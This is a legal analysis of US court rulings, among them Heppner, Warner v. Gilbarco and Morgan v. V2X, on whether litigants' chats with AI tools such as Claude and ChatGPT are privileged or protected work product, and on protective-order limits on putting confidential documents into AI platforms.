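Rakoff relied most heavily on two Second Circuit decisions about grand jury subpoenas. In the later one, from 2003, the court described work product as material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" in anticipation of litigation. It added that protecting papers in a lawyer's possession generally does not serve the doctrine's purpose if neither the lawyer nor the lawyer's agents prepared them.

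The earlier decision, from 1992, dealt with papers in the client's possession. Quoting *Gould v. Mitsui*, the court said that protection depends on a "real, rather than speculative, concern" that disclosure would expose the thinking of the client's lawyer. Rakoff applied this test because the FBI had found Heppner's documents at his home. Heppner failed it because of counsel's concession about strategy.

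Rakoff cited the 1995 and 1998 decisions in *United States v. Adlman* on the doctrine's purpose. In the 1998 decision, the Second Circuit drew on *Hickman* and said the doctrine preserves a "zone of privacy" in which a lawyer can develop theories and strategy. Rakoff also cited *Bice v. Robb* (2013), in which the Second Circuit refused to protect documents because their author was not acting as the plaintiffs' attorney. *Bice* is a summary order, a short ruling that the court does not treat as binding precedent.

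These decisions support Rakoff, since the court whose rulings bind him has repeatedly explained the doctrine in terms of lawyers. But they don't settle Heppner's case, because none of the passages Rakoff quotes is about a legal analysis that a client wrote alone for his own defence. Protecting what counsel asked for doesn't rule out protecting other material, and the court qualified its remark about papers in a lawyer's possession with the word "generally". That remark makes most sense for records that already existed, such as old invoices that a client hands to a lawyer, which show nothing about how anyone is preparing for trial. Heppner's reports consisted of that preparation.

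### Criminal Rule 16(b)(2)(A)

At the hearing, the defence relied on two authorities that do mention material made by a party. One was Rule 16(b)(2)(A) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A defendant who obtains documents from the prosecution before trial may have to hand over some of his own in return, but the rule exempts "reports, memoranda, or other documents made by the defendant", or by the defendant's attorney or agent, during the investigation or defence of the case.

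That wording describes Heppner's reports well, but Rakoff held that the rule was "inapplicable on its face" because the government had not requested the documents in pretrial discovery and Heppner had not produced them. Agents had seized them under a warrant, and his lawyers did not challenge its validity.

Rakoff was right about the scope of Rule 16. In *Nobles*, the Supreme Court had already read it as dealing only with pretrial discovery. It is still odd that prosecutors could not have made Heppner hand over the reports through discovery but could read them because the FBI had found them in a search. One defense is that a search warrant, unlike a discovery request, requires a judge to find probable cause.

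The rule could also have helped Heppner indirectly. It shows that the drafters of the criminal rules thought a defendant's own preparation deserved some protection, and they listed the defendant separately from the attorney. Rakoff did not consider that argument. Roth and Wexler go further, saying the federal rules explicitly give work-product protection to parties' own materials in both civil and criminal cases. For criminal cases, that claim is too broad if it rests on Rule 16(b)(2)(A), which applies only to pretrial discovery. Their claim is better supported for civil cases.

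### Shih v. Petal Card and the civil rule

The other authority was *Shih v. Petal Card*, the magistrate judge's 2021 ruling. The plaintiff in that civil case wanted to withhold communications with her then-lawyer, who later became her husband. She had prepared them for litigation. The magistrate judge let her withhold them as work product, whether or not the lawyer was acting as her counsel at the time, and did not require her to show that another attorney had directed the work.

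Rakoff disagreed with *Shih*, though he could have set it aside as a civil case. He accepted that work product can include material generated by non-lawyers, but thought that protecting material no lawyer had asked for would undermine the doctrine's purpose, which is to let lawyers prepare in private.

Rule 26(b)(3) governed *Shih*, but Rakoff did not discuss the rule's text, which covers documents prepared by a party as well as those prepared by a representative. *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the rule's coverage of documents prepared by a party as "about as clear as a rule can be" and calls Rakoff's work product ruling surprising.

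The word "party" would be nearly redundant if it meant only a party acting at a lawyer's request, as a defender of Rakoff might argue from the doctrine's purpose. The rule already covers attorneys, consultants and agents as the party's representatives, and a client who drafts something on a lawyer's instructions could usually be described as helping the lawyer. The separate clause on opinion work product also weighs against this reading. It does not list the party, which suggests that the drafters left the party out when they meant to.

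Roth and Wexler offer a better way to reconcile the text with the purpose. On their reading, the civil rule protects what a party writes, but an opponent who shows enough need can obtain it, at least when the party has a lawyer. The lawyer's own mental impressions get almost absolute protection. The concern for lawyers' privacy then explains why their thoughts get more protection than their clients' notes, but not why the notes should get none.

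So in civil cases, the rule's text supports *Shih* on the point Rakoff rejected, and his argument from purpose is not strong enough to overcome that text.

### Whether criminal cases are different

Rakoff did not develop the best defence of the result in *Heppner*. Rule 26(b)(3) does not apply in criminal cases, so no written rule required him to protect a party's own documents from a search. He had the doctrine as judges had developed it in *Hickman* and *Nobles*, both of which concern the work of lawyers and the people who assist them. The Second Circuit's grand jury cases, the closest binding guidance on how far that doctrine reaches in a criminal investigation, describe it in the same way.

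In practice, protecting a litigant's notes could also keep more evidence from the jury in a criminal case than in a civil one. In a civil case, the opponent can still question the litigant under oath about the facts. Prosecutors can't make a defendant testify, so a defendant's own writing may be the only record of what he knew.

Heppner's side could use that point to argue the opposite. A defendant has more to lose than a civil litigant, which fits the Supreme Court's view in *Nobles* that the doctrine matters even more in criminal cases. The concern in *Hickman* that people would stop writing things down applies to clients as well as lawyers. A defendant who knows that agents may seize and read his notes has a reason not to write any, and his lawyer will prepare less well without them.

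The Martha Stewart case, from the same court, also shows that a client's own writing can be protected in a criminal case. Rakoff did not mention it, but he could have distinguished it because Stewart's lawyers had been asking her for facts, while Heppner's were unaware of what he was doing. Still, *Stewart* suggests that a court can be fairly relaxed about what counts as a lawyer's request.

The concern that work product protection would hide evidence is a weaker reason for Rakoff's rule than it may seem. Roth and Wexler accept that some chatbot exchanges should remain open to investigators, such as those of a suspect in recent Florida shootings who asked ChatGPT how best to conceal the crime. Work product would not normally cover that question, because someone who asks how to hide a crime is not ordinarily preparing a case for court. Courts can also order disclosure of material that does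 qualify if the other side shows sufficient need. Protecting Heppner's reports seems the better policy, but Rakoff's reading of the Second Circuit's cases was reasonable for a trial judge bound by them.

Other courts can limit the ruling to criminal cases, although Rakoff's reasoning does not depend on that limit. Westlaw Today's *AI Privilege and Discovery in View of Heppner and Morgan* (2026) contrasts *Heppner*'s criminal setting with *Morgan v. V2X*, a civil case in which the court applied Rule 26(b)(3) and protected a self-represented litigant's material. But Rakoff never said that the criminal setting made the difference, and he relied on civil decisions such as *Gould* and *Bice* to reject another civil decision on its merits.

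If a civil court adopted his reasoning in full, the client with the collapsed roof would lose protection for the timeline she wrote for trial unless her lawyer had asked her to write it, whether she wrote it with a chatbot or by hand. The civil rule expressly protects that timeline, so a civil court has good reason not to follow this half of *Heppner*, as some courts later decided.

### The trial

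In February, Rakoff ruled only that neither doctrine protected the documents from "Government inspection". He did not decide whether a jury could see them, although Roth and Wexler describe the exchanges as "fair game to introduce at trial". Evidence that isn't privileged can still be inadmissible for other reasons, or cause problems once admitted.

Law360 reported that O'Neil raised one such problem at the hearing. He warned that if prosecutors used the documents at trial, there could be a "witness-advocate conflict", because his firm would become a witness in a case it was defending. Courts generally don't let a lawyer both argue a case to a jury and testify in it. The conflict could arise if, for example, prosecutors read the jury a passage as Heppner's own account of events, and the defence wanted to show that it came from something his lawyers had told him. Heppner has a right not to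 testify, so his lawyers would be the obvious people to explain the passage.

Rakoff called this "an interesting point" and told O'Neil, "you've put the government on notice." He suggested that if defence counsel became a witness during the trial, he might have to declare a mistrial. Prosecutors therefore had a reason not to use the documents as evidence, even though they had won the right to read them.

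The trial was due to start on 6 April 2026 but began on 21 April, according to Kansas Reflector's *Does Claude dream of electric gavels?* (2026). On 7 May, the jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to commit both, and making false statements to auditors. The indictment had also charged him with falsifying corporate records, which is not among the convictions.

In the prosecutors' account of the evidence, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* (2026), Heppner invented a $141 million debt that Beneficient supposedly owed to a company called HCLP. He told GWG's board that it needed to send Beneficient millions of dollars to repay the debt. When a board committee asked who controlled HCLP, he said it was independent, but he controlled it, and much of the money ended up in his personal accounts. He also had backdated documents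 prepared to deceive auditors, and he falsified the minutes of a 2019 board meeting, which went to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

It is unclear whether prosecutors showed the jury any of the Claude documents. Neither their announcement nor the *Kansas Reflector* article mentions it, but that is only weak evidence that they did not, because a press release leaves out most of a trial. They may not have needed the documents, since the case they describe rests on dealings between 2018 and 2021 and on efforts to cover them up, and Heppner did not use Claude to prepare his defence until 2025. The trial transcript would show whether the jury saw them.

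A transcript would be less helpful in showing whether the documents helped prosecutors prepare. The reports outlined arguments that Heppner might make on the facts and the law, and a prosecutor who had read them could have planned replies without mentioning the reports in court. There is no public evidence that this happened, but work-product protection is meant to prevent this harm, which would be very hard for a defendant to prove.

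### The sentence and the appeal

Rakoff was due to sentence Heppner on 7 October 2026, but in September prosecutors announced on their case page, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503*, that the judge had moved the hearing to 21 October. Heppner faces up to 20 years in prison on each of three counts and up to five years on the conspiracy count.

Kelly (2026), in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reported on 22 October that the sentencing hearing "was adjourned without a new date", according to a spokesperson for the prosecutors' office. The week before, Rakoff had allowed Heppner to replace O'Neil and the rest of the Quinn Emanuel team. Court records cited a "complete breakdown in communications" between the firm and its client. Heppner's new lawyers are Jonathan Bach and Alexandra Shapiro, who has represented the musician Sean Combs and the cryptocurrency founder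 Sam Bankman-Fried. It is unclear whether Rakoff has since sentenced Heppner.

Kelly writes that Heppner "reportedly plans an appeal" but does not give the grounds for it, so it is unknown whether he will challenge the ruling on the Claude documents. A federal defendant normally cannot appeal until after sentencing, so the delay also postpones any review by the Second Circuit.

If Heppner does raise the issue, showing that Rakoff misread the law will not be enough, because federal appeals courts disregard errors that did not affect a defendant's substantial rights. If the jury never saw the documents, the Second Circuit could uphold the conviction on that basis without deciding whether a client's own work with a chatbot is protected. Heppner's new lawyers would also have to deal with the concessions his previous lawyers made.

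## Warner v. Gilbarco: a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, in September 2024, alleging retaliation and discrimination based on her race, ethnicity, national origin and gender. The lawyers who filed the case for her asked to withdraw in July 2025, citing a "material breakdown" in communication and trust, and the court agreed on 6 August. Warner then represented herself, except at her deposition (sworn questioning before trial), where she had an attorney. Judge Drain recounted this history in a December 2025 opinion that let Warner bring Gilbarco's parent company, Vontier, back into the case but not add new claims.

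The two sides had already argued about AI. *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (Berman, 2025) reports that Gilbarco was reluctant to hand over some personnel records because it worried that Warner would upload them to an AI platform. On 30 October 2025, Patti responded by changing the protective order, which limited how the parties could use confidential documents they received in the case. The new wording barred them from uploading any document marked confidential to any AI platform.

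Gilbarco's side deposed Warner on 25 November. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* describes the questions about her use of AI as detailed. Patti, who later read the relevant parts of the transcript, called the amount of questioning "inordinate".

On 23 December, Gilbarco and Vontier asked the court to make Warner produce "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the lawsuit. They also asked Patti to reject Warner's claims of attorney-client privilege and work product, or at least to make Warner provide a privilege log of the withheld material within seven days.

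Warner replied in January that ChatGPT was a "drafting tool" and that the defendants "cannot discover what I think", according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. Patti heard both sides on 5 February 2026 and ruled five days later.

### The grounds for refusing the request

Patti refused the AI request on four grounds, in this order:

1. The motion was late. Discovery had closed on 5 December, 18 days before the defendants filed it, and they had not shown that they couldn't have filed in time.
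2. The material was not discoverable. Rule 26(b)(3)(A) ordinarily shields documents prepared for litigation "by another party or its representative", and Patti added emphasis to the rule's wording.
3. The material was irrelevant. If it was marginally relevant, the request was still out of proportion to the needs of the case.
4. Even if the material was discoverable, it was work product. Warner could claim that protection without a lawyer, and she had not waived it by using ChatGPT.

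The word "Alternatively" separates the first ground from the other three, so Patti would have refused the request even if the defendants had made it on time.

In the same motion, the defendants asked for signed releases to get records from Warner's doctor and therapists. Patti granted this request despite the missed deadline, relying on his broad authority to manage the case. He could have excused the late AI request in the same way, so his other grounds for denying it help explain why he did not.

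The second and fourth grounds overlap because Rule 26(b)(3)(A) is the work-product rule. The fourth mainly adds authority for applying the rule to people without lawyers. Patti cited two earlier decisions from his district, including *Anderson v. Furst* (2019), in which he had written that a self-represented plaintiff "has a right to assert work product protection".

Patti explained the third ground only briefly. He noted that the defendants had no evidence that Warner had uploaded confidential documents to an AI platform, and that her deposition did not suggest that she had. This removed one reason for asking about her use of AI. He told the defendants that their "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate."

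A plaintiff's chats could still contain something relevant. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), warns that a plaintiff's first account of events to a chatbot may differ from what she later tells the court. An employer could use the difference to attack her credibility. Patti's point about proportion is therefore more convincing than his point about relevance. The defendants had asked for everything about Warner's use of AI in the lawsuit rather than for her descriptions of particular events.

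US courts generally treat alternative grounds as part of the holding, so Patti's work-product reasoning is not dictum, whereas Rakoff's remark about counsel-directed use is. But work product was not Patti's only ground. If another litigant cites *Warner* to resist a request that arrived on time, the opponent can answer that Patti would have refused the defendants' request even if he had thought that using ChatGPT waived protection. Rakoff had to decide whether the documents were privileged or work product because he had no missed deadline or question of proportionality to rely on.

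In Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings*, lawyer Stephen Embry says he thinks Patti should have stopped after finding the material irrelevant. The order begins with the deadline, not with relevance as Embry says, and reaches relevance only after Rule 26(b)(3)(A). Still, a judge who wanted to decide as little as possible could have stopped at the deadline. Patti went on to work product and waiver, perhaps because the defendants had asked him to overrule Warner's objections.

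### "Tools, not persons"

The defendants argued that Warner had waived any protection by using ChatGPT. Patti applied the *Columbia/HCA* test, under which a party waives protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

Patti also quoted *United States v. AT&T*, a 1980 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, for the point that voluntary disclosure to a third person "should not suffice in itself" to waive work product. The law firm Paul Weiss presents this passage as Patti's own explanation, but it comes from *AT&T*.

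Patti then wrote that generative AI programs such as ChatGPT "are tools, not persons", even though people may administer them in the background. He did not develop the point. The wording may come partly from Warner's brief, which the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law cites for the phrase "merely tools, not persons".

Embry objects that the law treats many entities as persons although they are not people, which is a fair criticism of the phrase. ChatGPT may be a tool, but OpenAI is a company, and it receives what users type. A litigant who emailed her notes to a company would have disclosed them to someone.

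The conclusion doesn't depend on the phrase, though. Even if Warner did disclose her chats to OpenAI, the defendants would still have to show under *Columbia/HCA* that OpenAI was their ally or was likely to pass the chats to them. Nothing in the order suggests either.

Embry's better objection is that Patti assumed this last step without examining it. Patti did not discuss whether OpenAI trained its models on Warner's chats or when it might disclose them. Those facts could matter, but they probably would not have changed the result. A model is unlikely to repeat one plaintiff's strategy to her opponent in a form the opponent would recognise. The defendants might have subpoenaed OpenAI, but a subpoena can reach almost anyone who holds a document. Prosecutors could have subpoenaed Martha Stewart's daughter, yet Cedarbaum held that Stewart's email to her remained work product.

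In the order, Patti also quotes and agrees with the warning in Warner's brief that the defendants' theory "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting ...". Paul Weiss attributes the warning to Patti himself. He took the description of the request as a "fishing expedition" from the same brief. In his own words, he observed that the defendants had no case law for their theory, only a Law360 article containing rhetorical questions.

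Warner's warning is a good answer to the broadest version of the theory. If giving text to any software company waived protection, litigants would also lose it by using Grammarly or an online version of Microsoft Word. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law points out that the warning follows only if ChatGPT differs from Word in degree and not in kind. A court could accept a narrower theory, such as that protection ends when a provider may publish what users type, and still protect documents written in ordinary word processors, but the defendants do not seem to have offered one.

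### The employer's reports and the unread chats

The same order also protected two of the employer's internal investigation reports that Warner had requested, one from December 2022 and one from March 2023. Patti read them in camera at her suggestion. He found that the company's investigators had prepared them because they expected litigation, and held that both attorney-client privilege and work product protection covered them.

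Warner argued that she should at least receive the witnesses' factual accounts. Patti accepted that no witness had given a written, recorded or sworn statement. Warner also had the names of the people interviewed and could have questioned them under oath, but she never took a deposition. Patti concluded that each side wanted the other's "thought processes" while protecting its own, and he ordered neither to produce them.

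The outcome was even-handed, but Patti tested the two claims differently. The defendants listed the reports in a privilege log and supported their claim with two declarations, and Patti then read the documents. He excused Warner from providing a log, and the order does not mention any review of her chats, so he apparently protected them without knowing what was in them.

This is easier to defend because the defendants had asked only about AI use "in connection with this lawsuit", so almost anything that matched the request would be something Warner had prepared for the lawsuit. A log could still have shown whether some chats fell outside the rule, such as questions she had asked for other reasons and only later used in the case.

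A log might also have shown when Warner used ChatGPT. She had lawyers for the first eleven months of the lawsuit, and the request was not limited to the period after they left. If any chats dated from those months, Patti protected material that a represented client had made, perhaps without her lawyers' knowledge, as Heppner had. The order does not mention this possibility. Paul Weiss mistakenly writes that Warner was self-represented when she brought the case, so the firm would have had no reason to notice it.

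Patti didn't say whether Warner used a free or paid version of ChatGPT, what settings she chose or which of OpenAI's terms applied. McGuireWoods expects providers' confidentiality terms to be the main issue in later disputes about work product. *Warner* will give courts little guidance on those terms beyond its focus on disclosure to an adversary rather than secrecy in general.

### Privilege and opinion work product

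The defendants asked Patti to reject Warner's claim of attorney-client privilege, but he did not decide whether privilege covered any of the chats because he had already found that the material was work product. If anything, the authorities he cited weigh against a privilege claim, since under them voluntary disclosure to a third party generally waives the privilege.

Embry wonders how a plaintiff without a lawyer could claim attorney-client privilege. Some of Warner's material may have contained advice from her former lawyers. If she had pasted one of their emails into ChatGPT, the order would support withholding her chat from the defendants as work product, but it would not settle whether the advice was still privileged.

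It is also unclear whether Patti gave Warner's chats the stronger protection for opinion work product. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law says he did, under Rule 26(b)(3)(B). But the order quotes only part (A), the general rule, and its reference to "heightened protection" for opinions is in a passage Patti quoted from Warner's brief.

The difference matters because part (B) does not mention the party, and some courts have read that omission strictly. The journal cites a 2021 decision in which a federal court in Alabama declined to extend part (B) to a self-represented party, and a 2013 decision in which a federal court in California wrote that there is "no such thing as 'pro se plaintiff work product.'" The California statement is hard to reconcile with part (A), which covers documents prepared by a party.

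The journal argues for the stronger protection on policy grounds. A self-represented litigant has to do the preparation that *Hickman* describes lawyers doing. If courts protected only lawyers' opinions, a company could study a self-represented worker's strategy while keeping its own lawyers' strategy secret. Self-represented litigants are also less likely to know which notes courts protect, and may mix strategy with facts and feelings about the case. The journal argues that courts should protect the strategy in these chats but allow discovery of relevant facts.

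This is a good argument for reading part (B) generously, but Patti did not need it to reach his result. The ordinary protection in part (A) was enough unless the defendants showed a substantial need for the chats, and the order does not mention that they tried. A later opponent who does show substantial need will have to argue about part (B), and *Warner* will be weak authority for either side.

### Whether Warner and Heppner conflict

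Commentators disagree about whether the two rulings can be reconciled. William Goren, an attorney writing in Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive Work Product Privilege* (2026), does not think they can. Perkins Coie argues that they can, because the two courts applied the same principles to different facts. Neither judge was responding to the other's reasons. Both ruled on 10 February, and Rakoff's written opinion followed a week later.

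| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Lawyer | Heppner had lawyers when he used Claude | Warner had no lawyer when the defendants filed their motion |
| Material in dispute | About 31 documents that the FBI had already seized | Everything about Warner's use of AI in the lawsuit |
| Attorney-client privilege | Rejected | Not decided |
| A party's own preparation | Not work product, because counsel did not request it and it did not reflect counsel's strategy | Work product under Rule 26(b)(3)(A) |
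| Waiver of work product | Not considered | No waiver |
| Status of the chatbot | A third party, for purposes of confidentiality | A tool, for purposes of work-product waiver |

The rulings do not conflict on attorney-client privilege, because only Rakoff ruled on it. According to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, the main difference between them is that Rakoff treated Claude as a participant in a conversation, while Patti treated ChatGPT as a place to draft. These descriptions clash, but the rulings conflict less over the status of chatbots than many readers think, because Rakoff used his description to decide whether communications were confidential enough for privilege and Patti used his to decide whether Warner had waived work-product protection.

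Both judges could have reached the same results if they had swapped their descriptions of the AI. Patti could have called OpenAI a third party and still found no disclosure to an adversary. Rakoff could have called Claude a tool and still held that Heppner's documents were not work product, because no lawyer had asked for them. Heppner's privilege claim would also have failed on Rakoff's first ground alone, that Claude is not an attorney.

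The National Law Review attributes the *Heppner* ruling to the AI tool's consumer privacy terms and the absence of direction from an attorney, and suggests that changing either would change the analysis. Neither fact explains why Warner won, because no lawyer is known to have directed her use of ChatGPT and nothing in the order suggests that she had an enterprise tool with stricter terms.

One of the two remaining differences is that *Heppner* was a criminal case. Paul Weiss notes that Rule 26(b)(3)(A) did not apply there, and cites *United States v. Jimenez* (2017), in which a federal court in Alabama refused to let a criminal defendant rely on the rule. This difference can reconcile the two rulings' results but not their reasoning, because Rakoff also rejected *Shih*, a civil decision.

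The other difference is that Warner had no lawyer. Bloomberg Government reports that her self-represented status was the reason for the protection, whereas Paul Weiss says the court did not suggest that her status affected the analysis. The order supports neither account fully. Patti mentioned her status when he held that she could claim work product, but the rule he quoted protects any "party", and he did not say that a plaintiff with a lawyer would have lost.

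Because Warner represented herself, a judge could agree with Rakoff about Heppner and still protect her. Rakoff wanted to protect the privacy in which lawyers prepare a case, and a litigant without a lawyer has to do that preparation herself. Embry similarly suggests that Warner might have lost if she had had a lawyer and used the tools without telling that lawyer.

The reasoning in the two rulings conflicts when a civil litigant has a lawyer but uses a chatbot without being asked to, which happened in neither case. The client with the collapsed roof would be in this position if she chose on her own to draft her timeline with ChatGPT. Patti's reading of the civil rule would protect the timeline, but Rakoff's reasoning would not. However, Patti did not have to decide what happens when a lawyer is available, and her opponent could argue that his short order protects only self-represented litigants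 like Warner.

### After the order

As of 13 April 2026, AI Law Wiki's *Warner v Gilbarco AI Work Product 2026* (2026) listed no appeal or further activity in the case. It is unclear whether the defendants filed objections with Drain or how the lawsuit has progressed since then.

The defendants had little to gain from challenging the work-product ruling. A district judge normally overturns a magistrate judge's discovery order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and Drain could have upheld this one because the motion was late, without considering the plaintiff's use of ChatGPT.

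Other employers have continued to ask self-represented workers for their prompts, and some have made narrower requests than Gilbarco's. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, also an employment discrimination case, the court ordered the plaintiff to identify the AI tool he had used with confidential information, because the tool's name would not reveal his strategy.

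## Morgan v. V2X and court orders limiting AI use with confidential documents

Archie Morgan is suing his former employer, the US defence contractor V2X, without a lawyer. He says V2X subjected him to a hostile work environment and dismissed him because of his race and national origin, and in retaliation for whistleblowing and for opposing sexual harassment. V2X says it dismissed him for legitimate reasons after a workplace complaint about him and an investigation involving more than 30 witnesses.

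Both sides appear to use AI in the case, and in early 2026 they disputed what each could do with documents the other had marked confidential. Morgan complained that V2X was withholding an insurance policy that was already four months overdue. He said V2X wanted him to name his AI tool and accept limits on using it first, while V2X's law firm kept its own AI systems. V2X handed over the policy, but it also asked the federal court in Colorado to add an AI clause to the protective order and to make Morgan name the tool.

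On 30 March 2026, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that a self-represented litigant's work with AI can be work product. She nevertheless ordered Morgan to name the AI tool and wrote her own clause limiting the use of AI with confidential documents.

### Work product without a lawyer

Her holding rests on the text and history of Rule 26(b)(3). In 1970, the drafters amended the rule to cover material prepared by or for a party, rejecting some courts' view that it protected only what an attorney had prepared. This history weakens Rakoff's argument from the doctrine's purpose, at least in civil cases. Courts have since protected one plaintiff's diary, another's agendas and notebooks, and a third's notes on a deposition. Dominguez Braswell concluded that making protection of AI materials depend on a lawyer's involvement "finds no support in the rule's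 text".

She also addressed the stronger protection for opinions, which Patti had left unclear in *Warner*. On her reading, part (B) of the rule gives it only to lawyers and other representatives, while a party's own theories get the ordinary protection of part (A). So if V2X showed substantial need, it could obtain Morgan's thoughts about the case more easily than he could obtain its lawyers' thoughts. Her reading fits the wording of part (B) but not her statement that self-represented litigants deserve the same protections as represented ones. If the law firm Crowell (2026) is right that *Warner* applied the stronger protection, the two judges disagree.

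Dominguez Braswell noted that *Heppner* did not bind her and gave two reasons for distinguishing it. *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas Morgan's case fell under a civil rule that expressly protects parties. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyer, which a self-represented party cannot do.

The argument based on the civil rule would protect any party to a civil case, including one with a lawyer who uses a chatbot without being asked to, while the argument about the gap helps only litigants without lawyers, like Morgan and Warner. Dominguez Braswell did not have to choose between them, though her remark about the rule's text suggests she would protect represented litigants too.

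### Storage by the provider

The judge accepted that the providers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect users' data for training and other purposes, but she did not think this ended all expectation of privacy. Nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and she doubted that everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. She cited *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails that their provider stores. She also cited *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that information does not automatically lose privacy protection because an outside company has it. Both cases concern government searches, so she relied on them only for the general principle.

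She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for email, since companies design chatbots to encourage people to confide in them. This is the weakest part of her reasoning. The research she cites found that people often tell chatbots sensitive things without understanding what happens to the information, which explains why they confide but doesn't show that they are right to expect confidentiality.

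She did not need the argument to decide whether Morgan had waived work-product protection. Like Patti, she applied the adversary test and found it "highly unlikely" that an adversary would get a litigant's chats without using legal process to compel their production.

The exception for legal process does not undermine her conclusion. V2X cannot browse the chats on a provider's servers, and the provider has no stake in Morgan's lawsuit. V2X would have to serve a discovery request or a subpoena, and Morgan could then object that the chats are work product. As with Warner's chats, the possibility of a subpoena does not by itself waive work-product protection.

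Her discussion of privacy may be more useful to litigants who claim attorney-client privilege, because Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim partly for lack of confidentiality. But she did not rule on privilege, so they can cite *Morgan* only by analogy.

### Why Morgan had to name the tool

Morgan argued that a litigant's choice of software reveals his "mental impressions, case strategy, and legal resource allocation". Some precedent protects choices as well as documents. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit treated a lawyer's selection of documents from among thousands as work product because it could show what the lawyer considered important.

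Dominguez Braswell left open whether the name of an AI tool could ever reveal as much. The person claiming work product has to show that the material qualifies, and Morgan had only asserted it. He would have struggled to show it if he was using a popular chatbot, since millions of people use the same ones for every kind of task. The name of a specialised tool might reveal more. If a litigant used software that estimates the settlement value of injury claims, for example, its name could suggest that he was thinking of settling.

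V2X was also entitled to know which AI system Morgan had used, because Morgan appeared to have already put confidential documents into it. Proskauer notes that Gilbarco had no evidence that Warner had done the same.

The order gave Morgan ten days to name any AI platform he had used with documents V2X had marked confidential. V2X then had ten days to tell the court whether it wanted further relief or had resolved the problem. Morgan did not have to produce his prompts or the chatbot's replies, or name tools he had used only for his own notes. A Texas state court went further and ordered disclosure of what a user had shared with ChatGPT.

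V2X might need to know Morgan's subscription plan and settings, as well as the AI tool's name, to work out what the provider could do with the company's documents. These details would probably reveal no more about his strategy than the name does, so the judge's reasoning should apply to them too.

Some courts can also require litigants to name their AI tools for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* (2026) allows a judge to require a sworn statement that names the AI tool used for a court filing and identifies the parts it generated. The judge may also require the filer to certify in that statement that they checked every legal authority cited.

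### What the provider's contract must promise

The protective order in *Morgan* already prohibited disclosure of confidential information except in listed circumstances. Dominguez Braswell thought that sending such information to an AI provider that stores it for its own purposes might violate this ban, which did not mention AI. Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don't Let AI Violate the Court's Protective Order* (2026) gives lawyers a similar warning. The lawyer Joel Bush (2026) cautions in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* that the argument is untested in most jurisdictions.

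Both sides in *Morgan* wanted a clearer rule. The judge called V2X's proposed technical clause "over-engineered" and thought the company had written it to fit its own contracts with AI providers. Morgan proposed allowing any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms did not allow the provider to train on the documents or its staff to review them. The judge found this too vague. She also thought it was aimed at keeping out intruders, while she was mainly concerned with what the provider itself might do with the documents.

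Under the clause she adopted, nobody may enter confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract

- prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model,
- prohibits it from disclosing inputs to any third party, except where this is essential to delivering the service, in which case the third party must accept obligations at least as protective as the court's order,
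- lets the user remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

Anyone who relies on such a contract must keep written proof of its terms.

The ban on storage probably applies only to storage for training, because a right to delete documents would be pointless if the provider could never store them. The clause doesn't mention review by the provider's own staff, so it is less strict than Morgan's proposal on that point. It also has no exception for disclosures that a court or government agency compels. Since no provider can promise to ignore a valid subpoena, a strict reading would rule out nearly every commercial service. The judge can't have meant that, because she expected some enterprise tools to qualify.

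Bush thinks the clause is the best default for complex civil cases because its conditions closely match the data terms in enterprise AI contracts. Law firms and large companies can therefore usually meet these conditions. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that for now the clause would bar "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI", and her summary for Morgan named the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Turning off training in a consumer tool would not be enough if the terms still let the provider disclose data for purposes beyond running the service. For instance, Anthropic's consumer policy of February 2025 allowed disclosure in connection with legal disputes.

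A litigant who can afford only a consumer tool can still use it for legal research, organising their own notes and drafting arguments that don't contain the other side's confidential information. They can't use it to summarise or search the confidential documents. Retyping a passage into the tool isn't allowed either, because the clause covers information as well as files. If V2X marks thousands of pages confidential, its lawyers can search them with an enterprise tool, while Morgan has to read them himself.

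Dominguez Braswell recognised that this puts self-represented litigants at a disadvantage. She strongly cautioned both sides against marking too much material as confidential, but this will help Morgan only if he challenges excessive markings and she enforces the caution. In a footnote, she asked how people who cannot afford better AI will keep up, but did not answer the question. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* raises the same concern about access to the courts, but also notes that more AI use by unrepresented people may burden courts and opponents.

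A litigant could also run a language model on their own computer, so that no AI company receives the documents. The law firm Nelson Mullins has published an order that lists self-hosted models among the systems it may permit. The *Morgan* clause does not mention them, and its conditions are written for a provider under contract. A litigant in Morgan's position would be wise to ask the judge before using one.

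### Jeffries: documents that are not confidential

Five days before *Morgan*, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the US District Court for the District of Kansas imposed a broader restriction in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc.* People living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City, Kansas, allege that its emissions poisoned them. They are suing companies that owned and ran the plant over several decades, including Harcros, Philips and Elementis.

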